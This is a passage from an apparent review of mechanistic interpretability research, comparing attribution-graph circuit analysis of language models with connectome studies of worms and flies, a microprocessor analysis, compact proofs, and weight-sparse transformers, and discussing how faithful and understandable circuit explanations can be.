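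Asking participants for their reasons may help, but people's accounts of their own strategies aren't reliable. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that researchers can't look inside a person to check whether a reported strategy affected the answer. A pattern of mistakes may reveal more. Someone who believes that the model reaches Austin only through Texas should wrongly predict that suppressing Texas always removes "Austin", and should make the same mistake on every question where the direct path matters.

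*Understanding AI from the Inside* also proposes asking people to find the cause of a model's error or suggest a fix. For example, participants could see a capital-city question that Gemma answers wrongly and choose one group of features to change. Allowing only one attempt would stop them from finding the fix by trial and error.

People can also understand a circuit and still predict badly. A reader may know that both Dallas and Texas features promote "Austin", but be unable to work out mentally whether the direct path is strong enough to produce it on its own. Questions about the direction of a change, such as whether "Austin" becomes more or less likely, would be fairer to these readers than questions about the exact answer. But an overseer may need to know whether suppressing a group of features will stop a model from giving dangerous advice. That requires the exact answer, so the overseer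 would have to run the experiment.

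## Complete wiring diagrams without understanding in neuroscience

Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, but they still don't know what many of its neurons do. The diagram has fewer connections than many attribution graphs, so size alone can't explain the difficulty.

### The worm

*The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) mapped the connections in the worm's nervous system using electron microscope images of thin slices of its body. The work belonged to a programme that aimed to explain how an animal's genes shape its nervous system and how that system produces behaviour, according to Emmons in *The beginning of connectomics*. The wiring diagram had a major gap in the nerve cord, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis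 elegans Neuronal Network*, but later researchers added to it.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. They connect through chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and gap junctions, where two neurons exchange current directly. *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans* gives about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, while *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* uses an updated count of 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions. Many pairs of neurons touch at several points, so there are about 2,700 distinct connections. A pruned attribution graph for one short sentence often has tens of thousands of connections.

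Nearly four decades after the first diagram, Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*, wrote that the circuits underlying the worm's behaviour remain incompletely described. In *From the connectome to brain function* (2013), Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder asked what researchers need besides the wiring, and drew on invertebrates such as worms and crabs. They stressed three things:

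- **Dynamics.** Neurons respond to input in their own ways and at their own speeds, which a drawing of their contacts doesn't show.
- **Neuromodulation.** Some chemicals change how strongly neurons respond to one another, so the same neurons can take part in different circuits at different times.
- **Parallel circuits.** Signals can take several routes through the network, and the wiring doesn't show which of them the animal is using.

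The diagram also leaves out the sign and strength of many connections. For example, the worm's neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY but excites it instead by releasing a different substance. Researchers commonly assume that 26 of the worm's neurons are inhibitory, although *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* notes that electrical recordings to confirm the signs are still lacking. Other signals bypass the wiring. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) maps likely routes for monoamines and neuropeptides, two groups of signalling chemicals that act mostly outside the synapses.

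### Comparing the wiring with measured signals

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how much these omissions matter. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light, activated one neuron at a time, and recorded the activity of the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, met their strict criteria for a functional connection. Many pairs with a direct wired connection met a separate test for having no functional connection.

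A signal can travel from one neuron to another by many paths, so the researchers also simulated the whole network. They took the number of synapses from the diagram, estimated their signs from gene expression, and used common assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But over all pairs, R² was below 0, which means the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

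When Randi and colleagues fitted the unknown signs and strengths of the connections to their measurements, but allowed no connections beyond the diagram, the agreement improved but was still poor. They then tested mutant worms that have trouble releasing chemicals outside the synapses. The wiring predicted these worms' signals somewhat better, as one would expect if such chemicals carry some of the signals in normal worms. In normal worms, activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three kinds of neuron to which it has no direct connection, but these responses were weak or absent in the mutants.

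The comparison is limited because the simulation's assumptions may be wrong and the engineered worms moved much less than normal ones even before the researchers immobilised them. But the finding that some wired pairs of neurons pass no detectable signal doesn't depend on the simulation.

The measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. Modellers can also use the responses to test their models. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, researchers stimulated simulated neurons one at a time to produce a response map they could compare with the measured one. But a table of 23,433 responses is no easier for a person to understand than the wiring diagram.

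### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Complete measurements wouldn't remove every obstacle to understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They knew every connection and could record all 3,510 transistors at every moment. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated the first ten seconds of each.

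Engineers understand this chip fully, so Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are each made of a few transistors. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy.

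| Analysis | What it found | Why it misled |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disable each transistor in turn | Transistors that only one game needs | They perform general operations, such as addition |
| Relate each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that strongly prefer some levels of brightness | None of the five examples shown is directly related to brightness |
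| Compare activity across 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | Very simple interactions produce the same statistics |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences between parts of the chip | It missed others, such as an influence of the accumulator on the registers in Pitfall |
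| Summarise all activity in six components | Components that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Finding these signals doesn't explain how the chip processes information |

The second analysis resembles the way circuit researchers suppress features. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether each of three games still produced its first image. Forcing on any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 stopped just one game each. A transistor in an adder could be in this last group because only one game needs a particular sum as it starts, so it would be a mistake to label it a "Donkey Kong transistor". Analysts who label a group of features after suppressing it on a single prompt risk the same mistake.

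Jonas and Kording think the experiments failed partly because each game uses many of the chip's functions at once. If they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, disabling transistors would have been more informative. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could have looked for one.

They warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains, which differ in many ways, and they describe their use of the methods as naive. They conclude that neuroscientists would not understand a microprocessor with current approaches, which leaves open whether better ones would work. But the study shows that complete data are not enough to understand a system, and that an analysis can find real patterns without explaining how the system works.

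### What researchers have predicted from the fly's wiring

Fruit flies have given more encouraging results. The wiring diagram of the adult fly's central brain has more than 125,000 neurons, over 400 times as many as the worm, and 50 million synaptic connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule:

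dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T.

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value, g is its recent input, and T determines how fast the voltage returns to rest. When a neuron fires, each of its synapses onto another neuron adds 0.275 mV to that neuron's g, or subtracts it if the synapse is inhibitory. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches 7 mV above rest.

Besides the wiring, the simulation needed a predicted neurotransmitter for each neuron, which determines whether its connections excite or inhibit other neurons. It also needed electrical constants from earlier studies and one free parameter, the 0.275 mV. To study feeding, the researchers had to know which neurons detect sugar and which extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube.

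In one test, they predicted whether activating each of 106 types of neuron would make the fly extend its proboscis. They were right about 10 of the 11 types they expected to have this effect and 91 of the other 95, or 95% overall, but even always predicting no effect would have scored 87%. Across all 164 predictions they could test, 91% were correct, compared with 84% when this experiment is excluded.

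Two other predictions are stronger evidence because they were harder to guess. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. The simulation predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both. The second prediction was about two groups of touch-sensitive neurons that connect directly to the same neuron in the circuit for grooming the antennae, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The simulation correctly predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate that neuron. Someone who looked only at the direct connections would probably have expected both groups to do so.

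The failures resemble those in the worm. The simulation was wrong about a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. It also did badly with some inhibitory neurons, because simulated neurons are silent until something activates them, which leaves no ongoing activity to inhibit.

A simulation of this size can predict behaviour without anyone understanding it, so its success doesn't show that a reader could make the same predictions. But Shiu and colleagues also used it to find small circuits. They activated and silenced simulated neurons one at a time and traced the grooming response to a handful of important neurons, most of which biologists had already identified by experiment.

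*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) describes a model of 45,669 neurons that help the fly detect motion. These neurons belong to 64 types, and the researchers gave all neurons of a type the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They chose these by training the network to detect motion in videos, without recordings of neural activity. Besides the wiring, they needed the cell types, the signs of the connections and a good guess about the circuit's task.

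The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and focused on the ten that performed best. Together, these correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark, and which neurons detect motion. When they kept the wiring but set the unknown numbers at random, the model still predicted light and dark preferences, but not which direction of motion cells respond to.

The wiring and the task together still didn't determine a single mechanism. In real flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. It responded to upward motion in some of the 50 versions, responded to downward motion in others, and had no preferred direction in the rest. The average task error of the upward and downward versions differed by less than half a percent, but a recording from one neuron could show which version is right.

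More recent work has used the wiring to decide where to experiment. The review *Connectomes* describes a study of the fly's nerve cord, the rough equivalent of a spinal cord. From the wiring, researchers predicted that a group of eight neurons modulates the escape circuit. They identified the neurons' transmitter by staining, and found that activating these eight neurons with light made the escape neurons easier to excite. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) also predicted from the wiring that six cell types help flies see shapes, and offered this as a hypothesis for others to test.

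The fly's brain may also be easier to divide into parts than its size suggests. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* models the brain's activity and finds that small, largely independent groups of neurons describe it best. If experiments confirm this, researchers could study one group at a time without first understanding the whole brain.

### Whether a trained network has a short description

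Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a more general reason for pessimism. Kording had also worked on the microprocessor study, but a microprocessor at least has a compact design for researchers to discover. A trained network may not. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People have a meaningful understanding of a system only if they can describe it compactly.
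2. A network that does a complex task well must contain a great deal of information about the world.
3. Most of this information can't be compressed. People know, for instance, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no short rule would produce such facts.
4. A compact description therefore can't do what the network does. What people can understand is the network's architecture, its objective and the way it learns, which take up a few pages of code.

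Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the difference with two games. A player who follows three rules will never lose at tic-tac-toe. Nobody knows how many rules a Go player would need, and a player who knew any small number of them would still improve a good deal by learning the rest. Lillicrap and Kording also report that researchers could not easily compress photograph-classifying networks below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not make sense of even the compressed networks.

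The first premise seems reasonable for a whole network but too strict for a particular question. A list of the 50 state capitals can't be shortened much, but "find the state, then look up its capital" is a short description of a procedure that uses the list. Someone who wants to know whether a model reasons in two steps needs only the procedure, but being sure that the model has no dangerous knowledge would require checking the list.

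The evidence for the third premise is weaker than it looks. Failing to compress a network with 2019 methods doesn't show that no shorter description exists, and the number of units is a poor guide to how long a description must be. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose activity varies in only six dimensions. That network is linear and has unusually simple connections, but training can also make a network simpler. In grokking, which researchers have seen mainly in small networks, a network seems to memorise its examples, then suddenly starts to solve new ones. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network's internal complexity typically falls as this happens.

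The fly models fit the argument better. Lappalainen and colleagues described tens of thousands of neurons with 734 numbers and a repeating pattern of connections, and flies presumably inherit most of that pattern. Lillicrap and Kording expect what genes specify to be simpler than what an animal learns. A language model has no such inherited wiring. Its weights start out random, and nearly all of their structure comes from training.

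One problem with this conclusion is that people can understand how a network learns without knowing what it learned. The 50 fly models had the same architecture, objective and training method, but they detected motion in different ways. Knowing the training method helps an engineer build or improve a network, as Lillicrap and Kording say, but an overseer who wants to know why a model refused a request needs to understand the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording don't claim to have proved that people can't understand trained networks. They allow that people may one day do so, or that only superhuman AI systems will.

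### Where the comparison with language models holds

Much of what makes the worm hard to understand doesn't apply to language models. Researchers who have a model's weights know the exact sign and strength of every connection, and no chemicals carry signals outside the network. They can record every unit, repeat a run with one value changed, and easily do this thousands of times.

Neuromodulators make the worm's wiring diagram harder to interpret because they change which connections matter. Attention is a rough counterpart in language models, since it changes which token positions exchange information from one prompt to the next. Researchers can record attention exactly, but a diagram of the global weights between features, the closest thing to a wiring diagram of a language model, omits attention.

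The microprocessor is the closer precedent, because Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to it that circuit researchers have to language models, and still learned little. Circuit researchers have one advantage over them, because they can choose prompts that isolate a single operation, as Ameisen and colleagues did with 10,000 addition problems. They have also moved on from the classic methods in the table, although some of their tests still depend on switching parts off.

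Language models are harder to understand than any of these systems in one respect, because nobody knows in advance what the meaningful parts are. A transistor is a switch, and a biologist can find the neuron AFD in every worm. But a language model's neurons are often polysemantic, and its features depend on the dictionary used to extract them, so a larger dictionary can give a different wiring diagram of the same model.

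The fly study shows how much can depend on this choice. When Lappalainen and colleagues replaced their cell types with three broad classes (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the model predicted neural activity about as poorly as one with random values. They took their cell types from decades of anatomical research, but circuit researchers have no independent list of a language model's concepts to check their features against.

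## Whether an explanation can be both faithful and understandable

Each step researchers take to make a circuit graph easier to read may make it less faithful to the original model. A printout of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could use it. Anyone can follow the explanation that the model "knows its state capitals", but it describes no mechanism. Circuit researchers want an explanation between these two extremes.

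An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes the mechanism the original model uses. It is understandable to the extent that a person can use it to answer questions about the model correctly within a stated time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation fits a model, is well defined. Researchers can test faithfulness by steering, but testing understandability requires human readers, so the number of nodes in a graph is only a stand-in for understandability.

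### From the model to the published diagram

An explanation can lose faithfulness at three points: when a transcoder replaces the model's MLP layers, when software prunes the graph, and when a person turns what remains into a few labelled boxes.

The loss from the transcoder shows in the outputs. The best replacement for the 18-layer research model chose the same top token as the original only about 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts where the original was right and less than 80% confident. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. The figure also excludes prompts that the original gets wrong, and those may matter most to an overseer.

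Error terms make the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, so the researchers had to test the mechanism in other ways. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the graph ranks the effects perfectly and 0 means its ranking is unrelated to theirs. The graph is a fairly good guide to which effects are large, but the comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and some of the agreement may follow automatically from how the researchers switched features off.

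In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and to the error-corrected replacement, and compared how activity in later layers shifted. One layer on, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two shifts of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared difference of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the replacement's response is typically about the right size but points about 37 degrees away from the original's.

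The mismatch grows over later layers, as the direction gets gradually worse and the size can go badly wrong. This matters for an explanation like the Dallas one, whose steps run from early layers to late ones. The reader wants to understand the whole chain, but the graph is most reliable for neighbouring steps. Larger dictionaries also did slightly worse on this test, although they rebuild the model's activity more accurately and have features that are easier to interpret. A researcher who picks a dictionary for its readable features could therefore end up with a less faithful graph.

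The loss from pruning is the easiest to see and undo. By default, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and lowers completeness by about a fifth. But completeness measures the graph of the replacement model, so a high score doesn't show that the original model works the same way. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and the small model Llama-3.2-1B, yet its transcoders fail to reproduce 20% to 30% of the variation in the original models' activity.

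Nobody knows how much faithfulness is lost in the last step, because Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their final diagrams account for. It makes sense to leave out boring parts, but without that measurement readers can't tell a harmless omission from an important one. The researchers suggest a more principled method for future work, in which they would compare a set of similar prompts and leave out only the features that are active on all of them.

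The few available scores suggest that simplifying a circuit so that people can understand it makes it much less faithful. Birardi and Paulo's hand-made subgraph for Dallas had a replacement score of only 0.30. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a study in which researchers scored their circuits for faithfulness but interpreted smaller circuits, which had a faithfulness of 0.21. On the usual scale, a circuit with a faithfulness of 1 performs as well by itself as the full model.

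### The argument that the conflict is unavoidable

Better tools might reduce all these losses, but there is an argument that they can never remove them:

1. Some of what a model does has no short accurate description.
2. People can use only short descriptions.
3. Therefore, some of what a model does has no accurate explanation that people can use.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a version of this argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can grasp might take up a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is a billion times smaller. They argue that if such a short explanation were possible, engineers might be able to make the model itself far simpler. They add that any compression loses the edge cases, where risks often arise.

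Counting shows that some possible model behavior has no short, complete description. A model that answers 10,000 yes/no questions can give 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different patterns of answers. There are fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰¹ possible texts of up to a kilobyte (8,000 bits), so nearly all the patterns have no description that short. But training doesn't produce patterns at random. If the model says yes to even numbers and no to odd ones, one sentence describes all 10,000 answers.

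The size of the weights is weak evidence about how complex an explanation of any single behaviour must be, because the weights hold everything the model can do, whereas a circuit explanation covers one output or one kind of output. As with Lillicrap and Kording's argument, a procedure can be short even if the facts it uses can't be shortened. This also answers the point about efficiency, because engineers couldn't replace the model with the procedure alone.

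The argument is a problem for oversight only if some behaviour that overseers care about has no short description. Nobody has proved this of a particular behaviour of a language model, and proving it would be hard because no general procedure can find the shortest description of a piece of data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the opposite hypothesis, that neural networks contain explanations which people can extract and understand, but this is also unproven for large models.

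The second premise, that people can use only short descriptions, is true of what someone can think about at one moment. Given more time, engineers can learn how a processor with thousands of transistors works, because its design divides into parts that they can study separately. Whether people can use a description therefore depends on its structure as well as its length. They may be able to use one with 3,000 steps if it splits into 30 parts with few links between them, yet be unable to use one with 30 steps if every step depends on all the others.

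Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that AI models divide up neatly. They regard the models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly, and point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue instead that researchers should use discovery strategies from the life sciences to work out how a trained system is organised. Organisms are complex systems too, and biologists have found many mechanisms in them, so complexity alone doesn't rule out finding mechanisms in AI models.

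The point about edge cases still holds despite these replies. Suppose a short rule correctly predicts what a model does with 99.9% of requests. If the model receives a million requests a day, the rule fails on 1,000 of them, which may well include the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that looking for an explanation can lead people to overlook exceptions.

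Their alternative is representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. This avoids the conflict between faithfulness and understandability by explaining less of what the model does. An overseer might learn that a pattern linked to dishonesty is active, but not which steps made it active.

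### Measuring the trade-off with proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) quantified the trade-off in very small models. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. They found that the attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to.

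An explanation of how a model works can be used to prove that the model's accuracy can't be below a certain level. The proof assumes that everything the explanation leaves out takes the values that would lower accuracy the most. The guaranteed accuracy therefore stays close to the true accuracy if the explanation covers what matters, and drops if the explanation is wrong or incomplete. A good explanation also shortens the proof because there are fewer cases to check.

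| Basis of the proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check attention, copying and the direct path from input to output separately | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use the preference for larger numbers to combine cases | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also treat attention as depending only on a number's size | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

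The counts are approximate. The last column gives the number of values that someone who accepts the explanation would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully. With no explanation, that number is about 1.1 billion, one score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs.

The first piece of understanding makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next piece makes the proof only 16 times shorter and lowers the guarantee by 25 points.

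The trade-off also isn't fixed, because a more faithful explanation can give a better guarantee without being longer. When Gross and colleagues used a less careful way of adding two quantities, the guarantee in the third row fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the proof was about as long. Proofs of the same length also gave higher guarantees for models whose attention really did depend almost entirely on size.

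*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But the length of these proofs measures how much work a computer must do, which can differ greatly from how hard an explanation is for a person to understand. A person can understand "attend to the largest number and copy it" in seconds, but no one would read two million calculations.

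The biggest obstacle was noise that the researchers could not explain. When they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores, every error was small. But they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so their estimate of the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee was useless. For example, a million independent errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 1,000, but someone who can't rule out that they all have the same sign has to allow for a million.

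Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, the fact that the errors don't build up may have no short faithful explanation. A model might work partly because many small errors happen to cancel. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens.

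### When many explanations fit

So far, faithfulness has meant agreement with the mechanism the model uses, which assumes that researchers can single out one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and accept either.

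The researchers found 85 circuits inside this network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also took two possible algorithms, searched the network for places where either algorithm passed every interchange test, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

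These totals probably overstate the problem. A working circuit may still work with a harmless extra connection, and the two versions count as different circuits. The first test also checks only whether a circuit can do the job alone, not whether the full network relies on it. The interchange tests do intervene on the full network, but they did not identify a single algorithm either. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in these experiments, and the researchers doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an alternative explanation.

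As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, although the effect was no longer significant beyond four gates. A language model is much wider and trained on far more tasks, so these results don't show which effect would be larger in one.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that several explanations fit. Someone who wants to predict or control a network could choose the most readable explanation that works reliably. But an overseer who wants to know whether a model reached an answer by a forbidden route would have a problem if one valid explanation included that route and another didn't.

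A model may also use several mechanisms for what people regard as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit for one version of a task can be unfaithful on another version and share few connections with that version's circuit. A single diagram for the whole task would be simple but wrong for many examples. The paper instead sorts the examples by how the model processes them and finds a circuit for each group. This makes the explanations more faithful but gives the reader more of them to read.

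### Training a model to be readable

Researchers can also try to improve both faithfulness and readability by changing a circuit's units. On Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of dictionary features had about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits but were about as necessary for the task and as specific to it. Arora and colleagues found a much smaller difference in the number of units for verb agreement, so the best unit may depend on the task and the method.

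Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI went further and changed the model itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero at every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which a reader can follow without a transcoder or error nodes.

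The researchers used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well with every other node fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall performance. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model badly harmed performance, which shows that the model depends on them.

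The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and its diagram shows all of them. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. This explanation is both short and very nearly complete, so the two properties don't always conflict.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close a nested list correctly if the list was long enough. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Using an explanation to predict a mistake that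 few people would have guessed is better evidence of understanding than a feeling that the diagram makes sense.

These cases are favourable because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The third, which tracks the type of a variable, was still only partly clear. Even the bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out parts that have another 1,217.

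A weight-sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The method avoids the loss between model and transcoder, but it explains a model that people would not use. As a partial remedy, they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activity. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

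Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. When the researchers made the model larger and kept the same number of nonzero weights, its circuits became smaller and its predictions improved. However, they have not yet managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in a small dense model.

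### What happens as models grow

Several studies from 2026 suggest that circuits for simple behaviours don't grow in proportion to the model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) looked at induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. For example, a model that has already seen "Aunt Sally" predicts "Sally" after the next "Aunt". Induction took between three and 11 attention heads in models with 124 million to about a billion active parameters. A model with 410 million parameters used 11 of its 384 heads, and one with a billion used three of its 128.

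*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. It found the same parts in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, although the larger models spread one step over more heads. A reader could therefore reuse the outline of the explanation for a larger model but would have more heads to check.

How easy a circuit is to understand may depend more on the model's design than on its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six models. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share part of their computation, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads. In models without this sharing, circuits were more spread out and changed more with the input. Engineers introduced the sharing to make models cheaper to run, so any gain in readability was unintended.

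All three studies count attention heads, which are large and can do many unrelated jobs. A circuit of only three heads may still need a long explanation if each head's role is complicated.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are harder for replacement models to copy. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, but its error was 21.7%, and it had 235 active features per token compared with 88. Haiku, the more capable model, was therefore harder to copy and gave busier graphs. But *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* compared four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its own prompts, and the replacement for the largest matched its original at least as well as those for the two middle sizes. That study used different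 kinds of transcoder for different sizes, so it is hard to tell how model size affected the match.

There is less evidence about complicated behaviour in large models. Hendrycks and Hiscott point to a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. One slow study with older methods can't show that such work will always fail. But Gao and colleagues, whose circuits are among the most readable so far, also expect complex behaviour in more capable models to produce extremely large circuits, even on optimistic assumptions. On pessimistic assumptions, they write, such models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

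## Language models as readers of circuits

If the circuits behind complicated behaviour turn out to be extremely large, people may have to leave most of the reading to language models. Researchers have tried them in three roles. An annotator labels and groups the features of one graph. A screener looks through many annotated graphs and picks out the few that a person should read. An investigator forms hypotheses about a circuit and tests them by intervening on the model being studied. These tests can show that a hypothesis is wrong, a check that annotators and screeners lack because they work only from descriptions.

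### Annotating a graph

Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every step of their annotation pipeline. The model describes each feature using five text examples and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, then groups the features in three phases.

1. **Propose groups.** The language model gets the prompt, the three most likely next tokens and descriptions of the 50 most influential features. It forms named groups and leaves out features that seem irrelevant.
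2. **Assign the rest.** It gets the remaining descriptions in batches of 50. Each feature joins an existing group, stays out or, rarely, starts a new group.
3. **Refine.** It drops irrelevant groups, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

This costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585, so cost is no obstacle.

Patel and colleagues judged the quality of the groups by comparing them with those in the 15 hand-annotated graphs. A language model wrote a description of every group, including the hand-made ones, and then took two tests. In feature detection, it had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to a group. In text detection, it had to pick the five text excerpts out of ten that activated the group's features. The wrong options came from features that the annotator had left ungrouped in the same graph.

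| Grouping | Features grouped | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 34 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 27 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 49 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, all features | 208 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups did as well as the hand-made ones on text detection and better on feature detection. But feature detection favours the pipeline, because the pipeline groups features by their descriptions and the test measures how well descriptions can be matched to groups. A person may group features with quite different descriptions because they play the same role on the prompt, as when Ameisen and colleagues put a feature for "synergy" with features for Michael Jordan. Such grouping would lower the person's score. The test also doesn't measure how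 good the human labels were, because the language model replaced them with its own descriptions.

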